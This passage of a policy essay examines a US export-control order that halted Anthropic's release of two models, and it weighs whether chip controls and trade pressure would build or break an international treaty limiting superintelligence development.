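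Lawfare called the order the first enforcement of export controls on access to an AI model. Lawyers doubted that it was legally sound. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog said the export rules were a strained fit, partly because BIS had abandoned the Diffusion Rule, which would have put model weights on the control list. Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models looks increasingly shaky* quotes an expert who said export laws were "not a roving license to ban unsafe products". Anthropic obeyed without waiting for a court to rule. It had far more to lose in the United States than Dresser France did in 1982, and no other government had ordered it to keep serving customers.

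The order is good evidence that Washington can stop an American company from releasing a model, but weaker evidence that it would hold companies to a lasting limit. The order applied to two finished models, set no cap on training new ones and ended within three weeks. The Center for American Progress describes the outcome as de facto licensing, which later presidents could use strictly or hardly at all. A law would be harder to drop, but AP judged the Moratorium Act unlikely to advance in either chamber when its sponsors announced it. The House version went to committee on 24 June, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

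The order also hurt foreign users. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order shut out cyber defenders in partner countries. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry source said that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI. If they turn to Chinese models instead, Washington will be able to threaten fewer foreign companies in the future.

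### Whether pressure would build or break a treaty

Supporters of trade pressure argue that it gains time. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Denying chips to everyone outside an agreement could gain much more. The EUV ban and the rule against Huawei each held Chinese companies back for years. Even a short delay could matter. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving a treaty because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time. If a country leaving the treaty could not buy chips, the others would have longer to respond.

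Pressure can also persuade governments to join. South Korea promised controls on Russia once its exporters faced American licensing, and Iran accepted nuclear limits in return for sanctions relief. The draft treaty offers a similar exchange, with monitored chips for countries that join and none for those that refuse. This is an attractive bargain for a country with no realistic chance of building superintelligence first.

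Critics reply that the value of the extra time depends on who uses it and how. American developers kept training larger models while the controls slowed Chinese developers, so the delay did not make everyone more cautious. The controls also gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which would weaken a later treaty. Supporters can answer that China was already building its own chip industry, and that an imperfect chokepoint still gives more control than having none.

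The more serious objection is that pressure drives away the countries a treaty needs most. The United States would be asking China to help lead the coalition, admit American inspectors to its data centres and give up a chance to overtake the United States, after years of using chip controls to hold China back. China has responded to US pressure with Decree 835 and rare-earth controls, and the Dutch say they will not be dictated to over ASML. Finke also assumes that great powers in a treaty would face only minor material penalties for cheating and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, sanctions would do little to make them comply, while past sanctions would make them less willing to sign.

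Pressure on third countries would probably work if the United States and China agreed on limits first, because companies would then face one demand instead of two conflicting laws. European banks left Iran readily between 2010 and 2015, when their own governments also had sanctions in place, and a Malaysian data centre would have an even easier choice if Washington and Beijing both told it to refuse a training run. But threats to Chinese banks or chip factories are unlikely to produce that agreement, because a government that expects a decisive advantage from AI could accept very large losses to keep developing it.

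The middle-powers plan would apply the pressure without waiting for either superpower. Its members would act together so that no single country bore all the retaliation. Washington could still offer one member lower tariffs or more chips to leave, and Beijing could offer rare earths. The plan would need governments to fear superintelligence enough to refuse such offers. In 2025 the EU did not use its anti-coercion instrument even when Trump put tariffs on most of its goods, and a trade war with both superpowers would cost it far more.
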